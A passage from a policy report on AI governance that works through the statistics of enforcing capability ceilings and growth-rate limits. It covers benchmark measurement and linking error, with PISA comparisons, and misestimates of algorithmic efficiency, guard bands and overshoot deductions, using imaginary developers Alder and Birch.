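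### When errors cancel and when they accumulate

Suppose an inspector tests a developer's best model at the end of every quarter and files the result. The filed score then serves as the starting score for the next quarter. Over three quarters, the measured growth adds up to

(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + (y₃ − y₂) = y₃ − y₀.

When the measured quarterly changes are added up, each reading between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. Only the errors in the first and last readings remain, so the total error after k quarters is e_k − e₀. Its standard deviation is σ√2, however many quarters are added.

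The growth figures for individual quarters still contain errors. A reading that is 3 points too high adds 3 points to that quarter's measured growth and subtracts 3 points from the next quarter's.

If the inspector doesn't trust the filed score and tests the old model again at the start of each quarter, the retest has its own noise, so the errors no longer cancel. The table shows this for Alder, one of the imaginary developers from earlier, whose true capability starts at 150 and rises by 4 points a quarter. The first reading is 151.

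| Quarter | True score at the end | Reading at the end | Growth from the filed score | Retest of the old model | Growth from the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 157 | 6 | 151 (first reading) | 6 |
| 2 | 158 | 156 | −1 | 152 | 4 |
| 3 | 162 | 162 | 6 | 159 | 3 |
| 4 | 166 | 168 | 6 | 159 | 9 |
| Total growth | 16 | | 17 | | 22 |

The filed scores show a decline in the second quarter that did not happen, but they overstate the total for the year by only 1 point. The retests give more believable figures for the second and third quarters but overstate the total by 6 points.

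With fresh readings at both ends, each quarter adds two unrelated errors. Their variances add up to 2kσ² after k quarters, so the standard deviation of the total is

σ√(2k).

The total error follows a random walk. It tends to grow, but more slowly than the number of quarters, because some of the errors happen to offset each other.

### Three years of quarterly limits

The interval Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.1 implies a σ of about 2.75 points. The table applies this to three years of quarterly checks, assuming that errors in separate readings are unrelated and that the tests never change. The last column shows what happens if measured growth is 0.5 points too high every quarter.

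| Time since the start | Ceiling | Growth from filed scores | Growth from fresh readings | Constant bias of 0.5 points a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 2.75 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 2.75 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 2 |
| 2 years | 2.75 | 3.9 | 11.0 | 4 |
| 3 years | 2.75 | 3.9 | 13.5 | 6 |

An error of 13.5 points is about ten months of progress at 15.5 points a year. If the law allowed that pace from a starting level of 150, legislators would expect Alder to reach 196.5 after three years. Suppose Alder's measured growth always equals the full allowance. With filed scores, its true capability would end up between about 193 and 200 two times out of three. With fresh readings, that range would widen to between about 183 and 210, and Alder would have about a one in six chance of exceeding 210.

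These figures are for the worst case, in which a model's two readings have nothing in common. If the retest uses most of the same benchmarks, the two readings will share much of their error. With a correlation of c between them, the variance after k quarters is

2σ² × (1 + (k − 1)(1 − c)).

When c = 0 this is the random walk, and when c = 1 it is the telescoping sum. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the error after three years from 13.5 points to 5.6.

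Each refit of an index like Anthropic's can change the old scores, so an inspector has good reason to take fresh readings. Instead of adding up growth figures from twelve different refits, the inspector can score the starting model and the newest model in the latest refit and subtract once, which brings the error back to σ√2. However, the refit may also change the growth measured for earlier quarters, so a developer that complied two years ago may now appear to have broken the limit.

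A constant bias accumulates whichever scores the inspector uses. If measured growth is wrong by β in every period, the total is wrong by kβ after k periods. This error grows in proportion to time, while random error grows at most with the square root of time. A bias of 0.5 points a quarter exceeds the random error from filed scores after two years and the random error from fresh readings after about 15 years.

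A mistake in the allowance has the same effect. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (about 13 ECI points), with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67 (roughly 11 to 16 points). Suppose legislators wanted to hold developers to the historical pace and allowed 13 points of growth a year, but the true pace had been 11. After three years, developers could be 6 points above the intended level, even if every measurement were perfect. A wrong estimate of yearly efficiency growth would cause the same kind of error in a limit on effective compute.

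### Overshoot under a fixed or a moving base

With a fixed base, as in Nardo's target, growth counts from one date for good and the limit is a ceiling that rises on schedule:

x(t) ≤ x₀ + r × t,

where x₀ is the starting score, r the allowance per period and t the number of periods. With a moving base, the allowance starts afresh from the latest measured score. The two rules give the same limit as long as a developer uses exactly its allowance, but they treat a developer that goes over or under it very differently.

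Suppose the limit is 4 points a quarter and the inspector approves Alder's first new model at 154. Then a better test shows that the model was really at 160. With a moving base, the corrected score becomes the new starting point, and Alder may go to 164 by the end of the second quarter. With a fixed base, the limit at the end of the second quarter is 158, and Alder can't release anything better than its existing model until the limit passes 160, halfway through the third quarter. A regulator with a moving base could fine Alder for the overshoot, but Alder could still build on the extra 6 points in later models.

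Small overshoots can add up in the same way. A developer that exceeds its allowance by 1 point every quarter will be 12 points above the intended level after three years, or nine months ahead at this pace. If the inspector always finds the excess after the base has moved, each check will show the developer at most 1 point over.

A fixed base has the opposite problem, because it lets developers save up unused growth. If Alder made no progress for a year, it could then gain 20 points in one quarter and still comply. That would not help safety researchers who need time to study each advance. With a moving base, Alder would lose the unused growth and could gain only 4 points that quarter.

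Noise also affects the two rules differently. Suppose Alder truly reaches 154 but the inspector reads 151. With a moving base, its next limit is 155, so it may truly improve by only 1 point and permanently loses the other 3. If the inspector had read 157 instead, Alder would have broken the limit. For a developer near its limit, strict enforcement with a moving base is therefore somewhat harsher than the written allowance. A developer well below its limit, however, would prefer a high reading because it raises the next starting point.

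With a fixed base, the first reading matters most because its error affects every later limit. If the first reading were 3 points too high for Alder and 3 points too low for Birch, the two developers would have limits 6 points apart despite being equally capable. At 4 points a quarter, that gap is four and a half months of growth. An inspector could reduce this error by testing several of each developer's models around the base date.

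### Baselines that follow the trend

Thresholds that compare recent progress with an earlier trend involve the same choice. If the period used for the trend moves forward, it can hide steady acceleration, as Anterola and colleagues warn. Suppose a developer gains 15.5 points in the first year, and its growth rate then rises by half every year, to 23, 35, 52 and 78 points. Each year's gain is 1.5 times the previous year's, so a year-on-year comparison never reaches Anthropic's factor of two, let alone the factor of five that Anterola and colleagues propose. Compared with the first year, the developer's pace passes the factor of two in the second year of acceleration and the factor of five in the fourth. Over those four years it gains about 189 points, compared with 62 at the original pace.

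The year-to-year comparison is also very noisy. The change in growth between two successive years is

(y₂ − y₁) − (y₁ − y₀) = y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀.

The middle reading counts twice, so its variance is multiplied by four. If the errors are unrelated, the total variance is 6σ² and the standard error is 6.7 points. The true change in the first year of acceleration is 7.75 points, so an inspector could easily miss it.

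The baseline growth rate can change even if the period it covers stays the same. Anterola and colleagues note that better testing software or more computing power might also raise the scores of older models, and the baseline would then need reassessment. An evaluator could retest the old models and fit a new line to the same years. If the evaluator instead fitted the line to more recent years, the baseline would include some of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

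### Why ceilings drift too

A ceiling's error stays at 2.75 points only if the tests stay the same for three years, and AI benchmarks rarely last that long. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped relying on a set of automated research tasks because Claude Opus 5 had exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of them. It also dropped CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, because the best models scored at or near the maximum.

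When a regulator replaces the tests, it has to convert the old ceiling to the new scale. This adds linking error, and one of Anthropic's replacements shows how large it can be. In July, Anthropic added a harder version of its test of speeding up language-model training, which starts from code already optimised for speed. It published results on both versions for two models:

| Model | Speed-up on the old version | Speed-up on the harder version | Old result divided by new |
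|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× | 8.4× | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.5× | 14.2× | 4.8 |

Opus 5 was 2 percent behind Mythos 5 on the old version and 70 percent ahead on the harder one. Suppose the law had set a ceiling of 100× on the old version. If the regulator used Mythos 5 to convert that ceiling to the harder version, the new ceiling would be about 12×, and Opus 5 would exceed it. If the regulator used Opus 5, the new ceiling would be about 21×, and both models would comply. The two versions probably test somewhat different skills, in which case no conversion would be right for every model.

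Using more models reduces the linking error. If the inspector runs M models on both the old and the new tests and averages the differences, the error has a standard deviation of σ√(2/M). The next table shows the typical error after three years if the regulator replaces all the tests every quarter, by which time the scale has passed through eleven conversions.

| | Tests never change | Seven models link each pair of test sets | One model links each pair |
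|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling set at the start | 2.75 | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| Growth since the start | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.5 |

With a single linking model, the inspector tests last quarter's model on the new tests and measures the new model's growth from that score. This is the same calculation as with fresh readings, so the error in total growth is also 13.5 points. The error under a ceiling is almost as large, at 13.2 points. The objection that errors accumulate therefore applies to ceilings too, unless their tests remain usable over successive periods.

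Tests can also become less accurate while they are in use, because their questions and answers can get into the text that developers train models on. A model may then score well by remembering the answers. Suppose a model would answer half of a benchmark's questions correctly without having seen any of them, but a tenth of them were in its training text and it gets all of those right. Its score rises from 50 to 55 percent, which adds 2 points to its measured capability if the steepness is 0.1 per point. If another tenth of the questions leaked every year, the model would appear about 6 points too capable by the third year.

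Under a ceiling, all 6 points of error would count against the developer, as they would under a rate limit with a fixed base. With a moving base, each year's measured growth would be only about 2 points too high. These errors make the rules stricter than intended. If the regulator then replaced the leaked benchmark, scores would fall, and measured growth would be too low for a year.

### Linking error in school tests

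School testing has dealt with this problem for decades, and its records show how linking error behaves over time. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) has tested 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science since 2000. Each round repeats some questions from earlier rounds, and statisticians use these to put the new results on the old scale. A different choice of repeated questions would give a slightly different conversion.

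The OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014) explains how to estimate the resulting error. PISA's questions come in small sets. Let c_j be the change in the average difficulty of set j between two rounds, c̄ the mean change over all K repeated sets, m_j the number of score points in set j and m̄ the average number per set. The linking error is

√( Σ m_j² (c_j − c̄)² / (K (K − 1) m̄²) ).

If all the sets are the same size, this is the standard deviation of the changes divided by √K. It is small when the sets imply similar conversions and when there are many of them. An AI evaluator could use the same formula with benchmarks in place of question sets. If five retained benchmarks implied conversions that differed from their average by 4, 2, 0, −1 and −5 points, the linking error would be about 1.5 points.

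For PISA mathematics, the linking error was 1.35 points between 2003 and 2006, 1.33 between 2006 and 2009, and 1.99 over the whole six years. If the two shorter errors were unrelated, they would combine to 1.90 (the square root of 1.35² + 1.33²). The measured six-year error is close to this, so it grew roughly as a random walk would. One pair of intervals is weak evidence, though, and PISA measures something that changes far more slowly than AI.

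Two points is a small difference on PISA's scale, which was designed to have an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. According to the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, 20 points is roughly a year of learning, so 2 points is about five weeks. But the changes PISA tries to detect are also small. Up to 2018, the average mathematics score across OECD countries had never changed by more than four points from one round to the next.

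Norway's mathematics score rose from 495 in 2003 to 498 in 2009. The standard error of this change is 3.4 points from student sampling alone and 3.9 with linking error included. The change is not statistically significant with either standard error. Greece's score rose by 14 points between 2003 and 2006 and by 7 between 2006 and 2009. The apparent slowdown of 7 points has a standard error of 8.3, partly because the 2006 result counts twice, like the middle reading in the acceleration formula above.

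The OECD applies the same conversion to every country, so a mistake in it shifts all their scores equally. This distorts every country's change over time, but not comparisons between countries in the same year. If an AI evaluator made a similar mistake, all developers would appear to speed up or slow down in the same quarter. A regulator might notice the coincidence, but a real advance that spread quickly through the industry would look much the same.

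PISA has since changed how it calculates linking error. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), statisticians now refit an earlier round's data together with data from later rounds and compare each country's new average with its original one. The linking error is the typical size of these differences, and it closely resembles the shift in old scores when Anthropic refits its index. But the statisticians first align the two sets of results by assuming that the differences average zero across countries, so the linking error doesn't capture a shift that all countries share.

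Between July and September 2026, the scores of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 fell by 1.4 and 1.8 points. The average fall was 1.6 points, and each model was only about 0.2 points away from that average. For these two models, the new PISA method would report the 0.2 and leave out the 1.6. The 0.2 is the relevant figure for comparing the two models with each other, but a regulator comparing a model's July and September scores would also need to allow for the 1.6.

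PISA also doesn't recalculate its published scores whenever its methods change. In 2015, for example, it moved mainly to computer-based testing and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong. The OECD left the old scores unchanged and included the extra uncertainty when it tested whether changes over time were significant. A regulator that did the same would keep its past decisions settled, but would have to allow for more error with each change of method.

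PISA has sometimes abandoned the link between tests. The mathematics test covered two areas of the subject in 2000 and four in 2003. The OECD judged it inappropriate to report the 2003 results on the old scale, so it began a new one. It also began a new science scale in 2006, and compared 2003 with 2006 separately, using the questions the two tests shared. The subject matter of AI benchmarks changes much faster, and has moved from answering questions to doing long pieces of work with software tools. If an evaluator had to start a new scale, a ceiling or a rate limit with a fixed base would lose its reference point, but a rate limit with a moving base could resume after one more reading.

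## When the estimate of algorithmic efficiency is wrong

Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows run from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, so a regulator who writes one of them into a limit will probably be wrong. The regulator can count a developer's training compute, C, fairly well but has to assume a path for its efficiency, A. Call the assumed value Â. Officials then enforce the limit on C × Â, while the developer's true effective compute is C × A. The gap between the two is the misjudgement

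m = A / Â.

If m is 5, the developer's methods are five times as good as the regulator believes.

Assume that developers always go right up to the limit. Under a ceiling L, C × Â equals L, so the true effective compute is

E = m × L.

Under a rate limit of R-fold a year with a moving base, which counts growth from the latest measured value, C × Â grows by a factor of R every year. After n years, true effective compute has grown by a factor of

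Rⁿ × m(n) / m(0).

The ceiling is off by a factor of m(n) and the rate limit by a factor of m(n) / m(0). Dividing by m(0) removes only the error that was present on the first day. Any error that develops later affects both limits equally until someone measures efficiency again.

### Four errors

The examples below limit the growth of effective compute to fourfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute (C) grows 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency (A) about 3×. Together these make effective compute grow about 13.5× a year, so a fourfold limit would slow it considerably. If the regulator assumes that A triples every year, the limit lets C grow by a third each year.

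The simplest error is a constant one. A regulator might estimate A from open models while the leading companies use methods five times as efficient. Effective compute under the ceiling is five times too high for as long as the mistake lasts, but under the rate limit it still grows fourfold a year, as intended.

A wrong growth rate is worse. If the regulator assumes that A grows 3× a year and it really grows 6×, m doubles every year. Over three years, effective compute rises eightfold under the ceiling, which should have held it constant. Under the rate limit, it grows 512-fold instead of 64-fold, which is also eight times too much.

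Efficiency may also jump. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) predicts "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. For example, if two steps each use half the compute and AI keeps reducing the compute needed for only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, because the other step still needs as much as before. A regulator who relied on the old trend would miss the spurt, and one who projected the spurt forward would then overestimate A.

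If algorithmic efficiency jumps tenfold and the regulator misses it, effective compute under the ceiling rises to ten times L. Researchers attribute a jump of about that size to the arrival of reasoning models. When the regulator measures A again and updates Â, developers have to train their next models with a tenth of the compute, and effective compute returns to L. Under a moving-base rate limit, developers keep the excess and stay ten times above the intended path, which is a lead of 20 months if the path rises fourfold a year.

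The remaining error arises when efficiency depends on the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared the Transformer with the older LSTM. An estimate from small test runs would then be too low for large runs.

Suppose the regulator estimates that Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, are both exactly at the ceiling. Alder used 10^26 FLOP and ordinary methods, while Birch used 10^25 FLOP and methods that the regulator rates as ten times as efficient. The regulator tested both sets of methods in runs of 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, Alder's efficiency is four times the regulator's estimate, and Birch's is twice the estimate.

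Under a rate limit, the error depends on how a developer grows. If Alder spends its whole fourfold allowance on compute, it gains an extra factor of about 1.5 each year without the regulator seeing it, whereas Birch has no unseen gain if it keeps its compute constant and only improves its methods.

The table shows how far true effective compute ends up from the intended level. For a ceiling on raw compute, it shows how much effective compute grows in three years, assuming A triples every year unless otherwise stated in the row.

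| The regulator's error | Ceiling on effective compute | Rate limit with a moving base | Ceiling on raw compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On target | On target | Grows 27-fold |
| A is always 5× higher than assumed | 5× too high | On target | Grows 27-fold |
| A grows 6× a year, not 3× | 8× too high after three years | 8× too high after three years | Grows 216-fold |
| A jumps tenfold, unseen | 10× too high until the regulator measures again, then on target | 10× too high for good | Grows 270-fold |
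| A doubles with each tenfold rise in compute | Alder 4× too high, Birch 2× | Alder 3.5× too high after three years, Birch on target | Grows 27-fold or less |

The choice of reference model can produce a wrong growth rate even when every measurement is accurate. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the efficiency of a series of Transformers that use only some of their parameters on each token. Compared with an LSTM, the series becomes 63 percent more efficient each year as its compute grows. Compared with a Transformer that uses all its parameters, it stays twice as efficient, so its growth rate is zero. A regulator could get either rate from the same models, and after three years the two projections of efficiency would differ by a factor of more than four.

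### Leaving efficiency out

A ceiling on raw compute, like the 10^24 FLOP cap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, requires no estimate of A. But ignoring A has the same effect as assuming that it never changes, so m grows as fast as efficiency does. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024 if efficiency tripled every year, and fewer than 300 if it grew 6× a year.

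A regulator can respond by lowering the cap, but eventually a dangerous model may need so little compute that developers can train it on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett considers the extreme case where a single consumer chip is enough, and concludes that regulating AI through compute would then probably be infeasible.

The 27-fold and 216-fold figures assume that A keeps growing while C stays fixed, but researchers disagree about whether it would. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency grows in proportion to the compute developers use for experiments, so freezing that compute would eventually bring efficiency growth close to zero. But a cap on single training runs would still let developers run more experiments.

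Barnett (2025) presents evidence on the other side in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 methods used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. Limiting each inventor to the total compute of GPT-2's training run, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the methods. A quarter needed almost no training runs because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. Barnett's estimates omit failed experiments, so the inventors probably used more compute than he counted, but researchers under a cap would also use compute more carefully.

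Whitfill and colleagues also exclude the possibility that AI does enough research to keep efficiency growing without extra compute. Tadepalli (2026) modelled this case in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, testing whether AI progress could keep accelerating while the number of researchers and the compute that runs AI researchers both stay fixed. It did in 49 percent of his simulations. Efficiency growth was the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome, accounting for 45 percent of it. Progress kept accelerating in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

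If a regulator assumes a moderate growth rate, most of the cases where Â is much too low will therefore be dangerous ones, where AI is speeding up its own development.

### Estimates that are too high

An overestimate of A makes every limit on effective compute stricter than legislators intended. If A is really a fifth of the assumed value, the ceiling is a fifth of the intended level and may fall below the level of models that developers have already trained. The regulator would then have to order companies to withdraw working products, or exempt those products and give their owners an advantage over later developers. The rate limit doesn't have this problem, because regulators measure growth from each developer's current level.

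Overestimating the growth of A affects both designs. Under a rate limit, the regulator allows compute to change each year by a factor of

R / ĝ,

where ĝ is the assumed yearly growth of A. Whenever ĝ is larger than R, training compute has to shrink every year. With a fourfold limit and an assumed growth of 10×, which was Ho's best guess, a developer has to cut its compute by 60 percent a year, and after three years it may use only about 6 percent of what it started with. If A really triples every year, effective compute grows by 20 percent a year instead of fourfold. After three years, it is 37 times lower than intended.

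The same mistake under a ceiling would require each new generation of models to be weaker than the last. No developer would train a model worse than the one it already has, so in practice the ceiling would freeze capability at its current level.

A limit on compute may also slow algorithmic progress, causing the regulator to overestimate it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, algorithmic efficiency has improved about 5.4-fold for every tenfold increase in physical compute. If growth in compute drives growth in efficiency, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, slowing compute growth also slows efficiency growth. A regulator who wanted effective compute to grow 4× a year, and assumed that efficiency would keep tripling, would let physical compute grow by a third a year. Efficiency would then grow by only about 23 percent a year, and effective compute by about 1.6×.

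Regulators are likely to hear about overestimates quickly, because the developers who are harmed also have the evidence. A company whose methods are better than the regulator thinks has no reason to report it. If regulators correct Â mainly in response to complaints, most of the remaining errors will be underestimates.

An overly strict limit delays development, but making up some of the lost time may take little compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company whose compute quadruples every year. If the company starts a development programme a year late, it can follow the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. But with this spare compute, capability could jump sharply if a regulator suddenly lifted a strict limit.

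### Failing gracefully

A limit fails gracefully if a wrong estimate causes a small overshoot that doesn't grow, someone notices it, and the regulator can easily correct it. The table covers the size and growth of the overshoot. Neither design keeps the overshoot small when efficiency grows faster than assumed. A margin below the limit (a guard band) can absorb a constant error but not one that doubles every year.

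The regulator can notice an error only by comparing the capability of new models with the capability predicted from C × Â. Ho and colleagues' fitted equation can be used to estimate roughly how large the difference would be. With their average slope of 0.168, doubling effective compute raises capability by about 0.12 units, or 2.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If A grows 6× a year when the regulator assumes 3×, a model will score 2.8 points higher than predicted after one year. The error in the difference between two ECI readings was estimated earlier at 3.9 points, assuming the errors in the readings are unrelated. The excess would take almost three years to reach twice that error, and by then effective compute would be about seven times the regulator's estimate. A tenfold jump in A would add about 9 points and could show up in the first model that used the new method.

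An automatic alarm would find some errors sooner but would often go off when progress had not sped up. Ho and colleagues tested one on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, and it usually detected the change within two or three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. They consider it useful for flagging cases to investigate, not as proof. When they applied the method to real data, they found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, which would have been too little to trigger an alarm set at 2.

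A ceiling looks much better than a moving-base rate limit for correcting the error, because updating Â brings new models back to the intended level. But the update doesn't remove a model that a developer trained while the estimate was wrong. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte and are easy to copy, so one country might never be able to prove to another that it had deleted every copy. He also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. After a tenfold jump in efficiency, the compute allowance has to stay at a tenth of the regulator's planned level for as long as the ceiling is in place.

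The correction would also burden developers. If A has grown 6× a year instead of 3× for three years, the ceiling requires them to cut the compute for their next models eightfold, and they would have a strong reason to dispute the new estimate. Under the fourfold rate limit, the regulator would require them to use a third less compute each year instead of allowing them a third more. Developers could probably accept that, but they would keep the eightfold excess, which equals 18 months of permitted growth. To remove it, the regulator would have to stop them from improving their models for 18 months.

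### Why the same error costs more late

So far, this report has treated an error of a factor of eight as equally serious whenever it occurs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to treat later errors as more serious. Its model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Following the AI Futures Project, it assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and AI at the end of the period makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start does, given the same compute.

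On a capability scale from 0 to 1, the developer reaches one half after about 15 months and covers the second half in about 3. By Gan's formula, the first tenth of the scale takes six months and the last tenth about ten days. A regulator who learns of a jump in efficiency a month late would miss about 1 percent of the scale at the beginning and 25 percent at the end. A regulator who checked every quarter might find the developer at the halfway point in one check and at the top of the scale in the next.

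Gan also assumes that three quarters of the total risk of catastrophe falls in the second half of the scale. Under that assumption, an overshoot of a tenth of the scale adds about seven times as much risk at the end as at the beginning. Gan presents his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The factor of seven follows from the assumed distribution of risk, and the difference in timing follows from the assumption that AI speeds up AI research.

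A rate limit that worked would stretch the last three months over a longer period. But it works only if the estimate Â keeps up with the true algorithmic efficiency A, which is hardest when AI has begun to find new methods itself.

Under a ceiling on capability, the time available to detect cheating can shrink as countries add compute. Gan studies an agreement in which two countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres. If the country that is behind secretly starts again on the first day, it catches up with the leader's frozen model in 12 months. If it starts after a year, it needs only 8.6 months because it has more compute, and after two years it needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would therefore be in time at the start of the agreement but too late a year into it.

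### A danger level that nobody can locate

The argument for a rate limit is that we don't know what level of AI capability is dangerous. Barnett thinks governments may find it difficult or impossible to recognise the "point of no return" when they reach it. A ceiling above that point gives no protection, because developers can legally reach the point as fast as they like. If AI became catastrophically dangerous at 30 times today's effective compute and the ceiling stood at 100 times, developers increasing effective compute 13.5-fold a year would reach the danger in 16 months. A limit of fourfold growth a year would extend this to 29 months, allowing 13 more months in which smaller accidents might reveal the problem.

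The formal result that most favours this side is in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026). Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a technology that society can't undo once a company has scaled it up. The company and the regulator both learn about its dangers as it is scaled up and as time passes. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about the harm. They prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and for a broad range of preferences. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

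Under their speed limit, the regulator sets the highest level the technology may reach at each date and revises it as evidence comes in, rather than allowing a fixed amount of growth. If the evidence is bad enough, the regulator can keep the cap at the current level, which stops progress. The proof assumes the regulator can see exactly what level the technology has reached. It supports adjusting a limit to new information but doesn't address errors in the estimate of A.

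The case for a ceiling is that a rate limit only delays developers from reaching a dangerous level of capability. If that level lies at 100 times today's effective compute, developers reach it in about 1.8 years without a limit and in 3.3 years with a limit of fourfold growth a year, a delay of 18 months. If A grows 6× a year, they reach it in 1.4 years without a limit and in 2.2 years with a fourfold limit based on the wrong estimate, a delay of only 10 months. A ceiling set below the dangerous level would keep developers from reaching it for as long as the estimate of A remained accurate.

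In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan compares a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe with rules that fix how a company divides its compute, which, like a rate limit, largely settle the schedule in advance. The uncertain quantity in his paper is the productivity of safety research. If safety research is less productive than the regulator expected, the cap leads to a longer delay, while the fixed shares of compute lead to more risk. In his scenario, a company that devoted all its compute to safety would need at least 17 months to make its final model safe enough for the cap, or at least 34 months if safety research were half as productive. The company could take only 30 months without losing its lead to a rival, so in the second case the regulator would have to give up either the cap or the lead.

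The rival also affects when a limit should slow progress. The AI Futures Project objects to rules that fix companies' compute shares because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help with safety research. But in Gan's model of two countries, a cap on the leader's monthly risk, which slows the leader late, raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent if the other country keeps racing, because the rival draws level just as both countries' systems become most dangerous. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which spread the delay over the whole period, lower the chance to 41 percent. This is an argument against one country adopting a late-acting limit alone, but it has much less force against a ceiling that binds both countries, like the one in Plan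 A.

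## Rules that combine both designs and allow for error

A regulator can make a plain ceiling or a plain rate limit more reliable in several ways, though most of them also make the rule stricter or more expensive to enforce.

### Guard bands

A guard band is a margin between the legal limit and the highest reading an inspector will accept. Engineers use guard bands when inspecting manufactured goods because a limit alone is unreliable for anything close to it. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) proves that if a factory approves every production process whose estimated quality clears a threshold, a process exactly at the threshold passes about half the time. An AI model exactly at a capability ceiling would also pass about half the time.

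If an inspector averages n independent readings, the margin that keeps this chance down to 5 percent is

g = 1.645 × σ / √n.

With one reading and a σ of 2.75, g is about 4.5 points. That is about three and a half months of progress at 15.5 points a year. Under a ceiling of 170, the inspector would accept readings up to 165.5, and a model truly at 170 would pass one time in 20.

This protection burdens developers whose models comply with the law. A model with a true level of 165.5 is 4.5 points below the legal ceiling but still fails half the time. To pass 19 times out of 20, a developer has to stop at about 161, which is seven months of progress below the ceiling. Four independent sets of benchmarks would halve the margin, but evaluators already struggle to find enough hard tests for one.

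Guard bands work poorly for growth over short periods. If the errors in two readings are unrelated, the margin for the difference between them is 6.4 points. To comply with a limit of 4 points a quarter, a developer's measured score would then have to fall by 2.4 points. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the margin would take up half of the quarterly allowance. Yearly checks are more practical, because the 6.4-point margin leaves 9.6 of the 16 points allowed.

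A margin calculated from noise does not remove bias, and the five-point offset between Alder and Birch would use up the whole margin. The size of the noise is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's public index, the top of the 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5, which is equivalent to a one-sided 95 percent margin, is 3.3 points above the model's score. Anthropic's 95 percent interval for Claude Mythos 5.1 is wider and reaches 7 points above the score.

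Some engineers set the margin by judgement. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) applies a guard band to one kind of error, accepting a system only if its rate of that error is below half the 56 percent expected from random guessing. A margin like this may absorb some unknown bias, but nobody can say how much.

### Deducting overshoot from later allowances

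Under a rate limit with a moving base, the regulator can recover excess growth by deducting it from the next allowance. If y is the latest reading, L the limit that applied to it and r the allowance per period, the next limit is

y + r − (y − L) = L + r.

The reading cancels out, so the next limit is the same as it would have been without the overshoot. If developers may also carry over unused growth, the rule becomes a rate limit with a fixed base. Errors then don't accumulate in a random walk, as they do when each limit is set from a fresh reading.

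A false overshoot does little lasting harm under this rule. If Alder is truly at 154, exactly on schedule, but the inspector measures 157, Alder's next limit is still 158. Correcting a real overshoot takes a long time. After a missed tenfold jump in algorithmic efficiency, full deduction under a fourfold yearly limit would stop a developer's growth for 20 months. Deducting half of each allowance would let the developer keep improving, but the correction would take 40 months. The regulator also has to notice the jump before it can deduct anything.

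Cancelling unused growth would prevent the sudden jump that carry-over allows after a pause, but a reading that was low by chance would then reduce all later limits, and a high one would never raise them. A developer that always went exactly to its limit would lose an average of about 0.4σ, or 1.1 points, a quarter, so its real allowance would be 2.9 points instead of 4. A gentler solution is to allow carry-over but cap growth in any single quarter at, for example, 8 points. After a year without progress, Alder could then gain 8 points in one quarter instead of 20.

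Deductions do not correct an error in the opening score or in the allowance. Epoch AI estimates that its index has grown 14 points a year since September 2024, while another Epoch AI analysis gives about 15 points a year since April 2024. Legislators who wanted to limit growth to the recent pace could choose either figure, and after three years the two limits would be about 3 points apart.

### Testing old models again

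A fixed schedule is useful only if the scale stays fixed too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 152.03 in an earlier table of Epoch AI's index, whose newest models date from December 2025, and 153.31 in a later version. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 133 days after GPT-5.2, scores 158.67 in that later version. Growth between the two models is 14.7 points a year if an auditor takes both scores from the later version, and 18.2 if the auditor uses the old score for GPT-5.2. Under a limit of 16 points a year, OpenAI would comply in the first case but not in the second.

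A rule can prevent this by requiring the auditor to test reference models at every audit, on the same tests and with the same software as the new model, and to take all the scores from one fit. The reference models should include the developer's previous model, because correcting its old score by the average shift of other models is not enough. Between the two Epoch AI versions, the ten highest-scoring models in the earlier table (excluding GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150) moved down by only 0.2 points on average. But individual models moved by up to 1.3 points in either direction, and GPT-5.2 moved up by 1.3 points.

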